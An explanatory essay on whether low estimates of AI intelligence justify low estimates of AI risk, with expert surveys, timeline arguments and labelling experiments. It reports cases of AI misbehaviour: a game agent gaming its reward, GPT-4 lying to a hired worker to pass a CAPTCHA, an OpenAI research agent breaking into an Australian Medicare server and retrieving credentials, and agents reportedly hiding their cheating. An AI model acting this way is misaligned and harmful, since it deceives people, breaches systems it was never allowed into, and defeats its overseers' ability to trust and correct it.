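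A system can also cause harm without having goals of its own. Brookings describes AI models as "tools, not autonomous beings with their own goals and purposes", but then explains why tools can still go wrong. In one experiment, developers rewarded a program for scoring points in a racing game, expecting it to learn to win, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points. In another, researchers asked GPT-4 to hire a person to get it past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out of websites. GPT-4 told the worker it had a vision impairment. It didn't need its own goals to lie, because the lie served the task people had given it.

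Today's narrow systems can still do widespread damage, contrary to Brookings's reply that their narrowness limits it. Harm requires only enough capability for the task, access to something that matters, and a flawed objective. The racing program had the skill and the flawed objective, but access only to a game. Robodebt had access to welfare records and could issue debt notices, so a bad rule and simple division were enough to hurt hundreds of thousands of people. How far the damage spreads depends at least as much on access as on intelligence. A malicious user or a software bug can also cause harm without a flawed objective, as the faults in Horizon did.

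Robodebt harmed people, but it ended when the government scrapped it. To cause a catastrophe that nobody could stop, a system would have to be able to resist correction, or have so much access that one failure did irreversible damage. Someone can therefore consistently believe that software is harming people now and that no current system could cause a catastrophe. But a general judgment that current systems aren't intelligent is not enough to support the second belief. Anyone who holds it has to say which ability is missing and keep checking that it is still missing.

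In July 2025, Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. Just over a year later, METR's estimate for Anthropic made that claim look out of date.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

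This service lets the public request statistics. The agent found a way to run its own instructions on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare breach at the time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the breach. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message about a day and a half later.

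The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) quotes the company's 29 September statement that the model had "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics". The email's error matters because credentials can let an intruder into other systems.

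The direct harm seems to have been small. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that neither the government nor OpenAI had found evidence that patients' records had been accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to report it. The breaches also affected Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

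The agent had all three ingredients of harm: enough hacking skill to exploit one weakness, a live internet connection, and a research task with no effective limit on how to complete it. It could breach the server whether or not it understood what Medicare is, and people who consider LLMs parrots would have to explain the breach just as much as people who consider them minds.

They could also agree on the remedy. OpenAI cut off live internet access in these research environments and gave its agents stored copies of web pages instead. It also said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. These measures reduce access and improve supervision without changing how intelligent the model is. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, told Smalley and Greig that nobody should rely on a system to contain itself, because agents can "keep pursuing an objective when the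 obvious route is blocked".

A sceptic could object that an agent able to find its own way into a government server has shown some of the intelligence that critics deny. If so, that is a reason to drop the premise that the system isn't intelligent, but it doesn't show that unintelligent systems are safe. A better objection is that one research agent, running without normal safeguards, is weak evidence of how often public products do the same. OpenAI found the breach among billions of runs, so such events may be very rare. But over billions of runs, even a one-in-a-billion failure would probably happen several times.

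### If AGI needs a new design

People who think there is plenty of time before AGI often argue that LLMs can never become AGI, so it must wait for a new design. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that a new design is necessary and asks how long it would take to arrive.

Alexander dates the transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an equally important discovery, and 16 for one as important as deep learning.

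The same rule gives the chance that a discovery will come sooner. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between one breakthrough and the next, there is a 25 per cent chance that it falls in the last quarter of the gap. In that case, at least three quarters of the gap has passed, so the remaining wait is at most a third of the time since the last breakthrough. A third of nine years is three, and a third of 16 is a little over five. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new design should put the chance of getting that design within three to five years at 25 per cent.

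He gives the 25 and 50 per cent figures for the first two discoveries in the table below. The other figures come from applying his rule to the remaining possibilities, including the multilayer neural network, which he dates to 1967.

| Discovery needed is as big as | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
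| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multilayer network (1967) | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The answer depends heavily on how big a discovery AGI needs, and the rule contains no information about that. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. If he is right, the last row is irrelevant. AGI might also need two or three discoveries instead of one.

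He says three to five years is about as long as people who expect LLMs to become AGI think it will take. This comparison is a little unfair, because one side gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving in that time, while the other expects it to. Someone who follows his rule would still expect to wait nine to 16 years. Doubting LLMs is therefore a good reason to expect AGI later, but not to treat it as too distant to matter. A 25 per cent chance of an extremely risky technology within five years would justify a lot of preparation.

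Alexander suspects his rule is too slow, since the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI systems are beginning to help them. He also expects companies to exploit a new design quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. If LLMs stopped improving, he thinks companies would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already had. This last point is the most speculative, because it assumes one of the alternatives would work.

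### A critic who isn't reassured

Alexander names Marcus as one of the sceptics who think AI research went wrong with LLMs, but Marcus doesn't find that view comforting. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he told an audience in December 2025 that LLMs are "not AGI" and that "you can't really align them".

His reason is that LLMs lack world models. They make things up even when developers tell them not to, and they might also harm people despite being told not to. On this view the lack of intelligence is part of the danger, because a system that doesn't grasp what counts as harm can't reliably follow a rule against it. A programmer who commented on Mounk's essay argued similarly that developers can make AI systems honest only by patching one topic at a time, because the systems are stochastic parrots.

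Marcus overstates the case if he means that nobody can influence how LLMs behave, since they follow most ordinary instructions. The missing world model he blames for their failures could easily explain why a chatbot invents a court case. It explains less naturally why OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating after the Hugging Face attack, because hiding something suggests some prediction of how the people in charge would react. Still, his position is coherent, so a low opinion of a system's intelligence doesn't commit anyone to a low estimate of its risks.

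### What AI experts believe

LeCun shares Marcus's doubts about LLMs but puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at about 99 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The survey got 111 responses. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

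| Statement | Agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |
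| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

Field's summary gives the first figure as 78 per cent. Comparing it with the last row shows that many experts don't treat doubts about current AI as a reason not to be concerned. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of the sample did not agree that existing methods can produce AGI but still thought researchers should be concerned. They make up at least two thirds of those who did not agree.

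However, it is easy to agree that researchers should be concerned, and at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed both with that and with the claim that the risks are overstated. Some respondents reasoned from "not AGI" to "not dangerous". Asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about LLMs.

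Field found that respondents tended to fall into two groups. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool thought the risks were overstated, expected to be able to switch systems off, and wanted AGI sooner. Those who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own. The first group also knew less about AI safety research. For example, 41 per cent of those who knew little about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew it well or fairly well.

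Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The survey can't establish this, because scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the whole subject silly has little reason to learn its vocabulary. Safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their job, could also explain some of the pattern, although there were only about ten of them. The relationship is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated. That accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

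Respondents may also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. About 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, but half the sample expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use Field's data to argue the opposite, that they worry because they don't know how the systems work.

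In the survey's only test of causation, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each reading, so the test could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of familiarity.

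About 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in safety were probably more likely to. The 77 per cent is therefore more useful as evidence that concern is common among experts than as an estimate of how common it is.

### Changing only the word

Psychologists can test the effect of a label more directly by describing the same system in different words. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments, with 397 and 622 participants. In the first, each participant saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model", with no other information about the system. Participants rated how complex, controllable, familiar and humanlike it seemed, among other things, and whether it or a person would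 be better at tasks such as diagnosing patients.

The second experiment used short stories from an earlier study, in which either a manager or an "algorithm" made decisions about workers. In that study, people trusted the algorithm less than the manager with hiring and evaluating staff, but trusted the two about equally with assigning and scheduling work. Langer and colleagues kept the stories and changed the word for the system. Across the two experiments, terminology affected both how people perceived a system, including how complex it seemed, and how much they trusted it.

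These designs are better than Field's for showing cause, because only the word differed. They show that a label can change how people judge software that behaves identically. An agency could therefore make a program sound more or less advanced by choosing its name, and Langer and colleagues warn that people can use terminology strategically. But the experiments measured trust and perceived properties, not fear. Someone might think "AI" more capable than a "computer program" and so trust it more, or think it harder to control and so trust it less. None of the ten terms described a system as "not really intelligent", either.

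The AIMS survey of American attitudes comes closer to that question. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that people were more concerned about "sentient AI" than about AI in general. This fits the idea that people link danger to an inner life, a link that could make them too relaxed about systems they believe have none. The comparison is looser than Langer's because the two wordings came from separate surveys, and because "sentient" describes a different kind of system, which respondents may have imagined as more powerful.

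### Whether talk of AGI hides present harms

Some critics think the opposite, that talk of AGI distracts people from what AI is doing now. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Quillette's *Terminators and Parrots* argues that hyperbole about AGI draws attention away from real threats. It also rejects the phrase "stochastic parrots" as entirely inaccurate, so critics can consider talk of AGI a distraction without dismissing the abilities of current systems.

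In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. They showed participants news headlines that depicted AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about it without reducing concern about present harms.

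This is strong evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one of these things at a time. The samples were large, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. But reading a few headlines is a mild treatment compared with years of news coverage. Public opinion may also have changed since then. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll from September 2026 in which two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

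The experiments measured opinions, so they don't test a more serious version of the charge, which concerns time and money. The public can worry about superintelligence and benefits software at once, but parliamentary committees have limited time and funders have limited money. If ministers spend a summit on superintelligence, they have less time for benefits software. Brookings makes this kind of argument, citing researchers' limited resources. Testing it would require tracking budgets, research posts and legislative time.

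The little evidence there is doesn't clearly support the charge that concern about existential risk crowds out attention to present harms. Brookings reports, with approval, that policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in 2025. If the charge were true, rules against present harms should then have become easier to pass. The following year, EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They may have done so for unrelated reasons, including pressure from business, but the shift away from existential risk did not automatically bring more attention to present harms.

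Both kinds of risk can also require the same work. The Medicare breach was a present harm to a public agency, but it also involved an agent getting round an obstacle without its developers noticing, as people who fear losing control of AI predict. Australia's review of the breach is examining what AI companies must report and whether existing law can deal with such incidents. Better reporting would help whether the next breach exposed a table of statistics or something much worse. Although Brookings doubts the urgency, it also supports continued research on misalignment in today's models, partly because it might provide clues to the more distant dangers.
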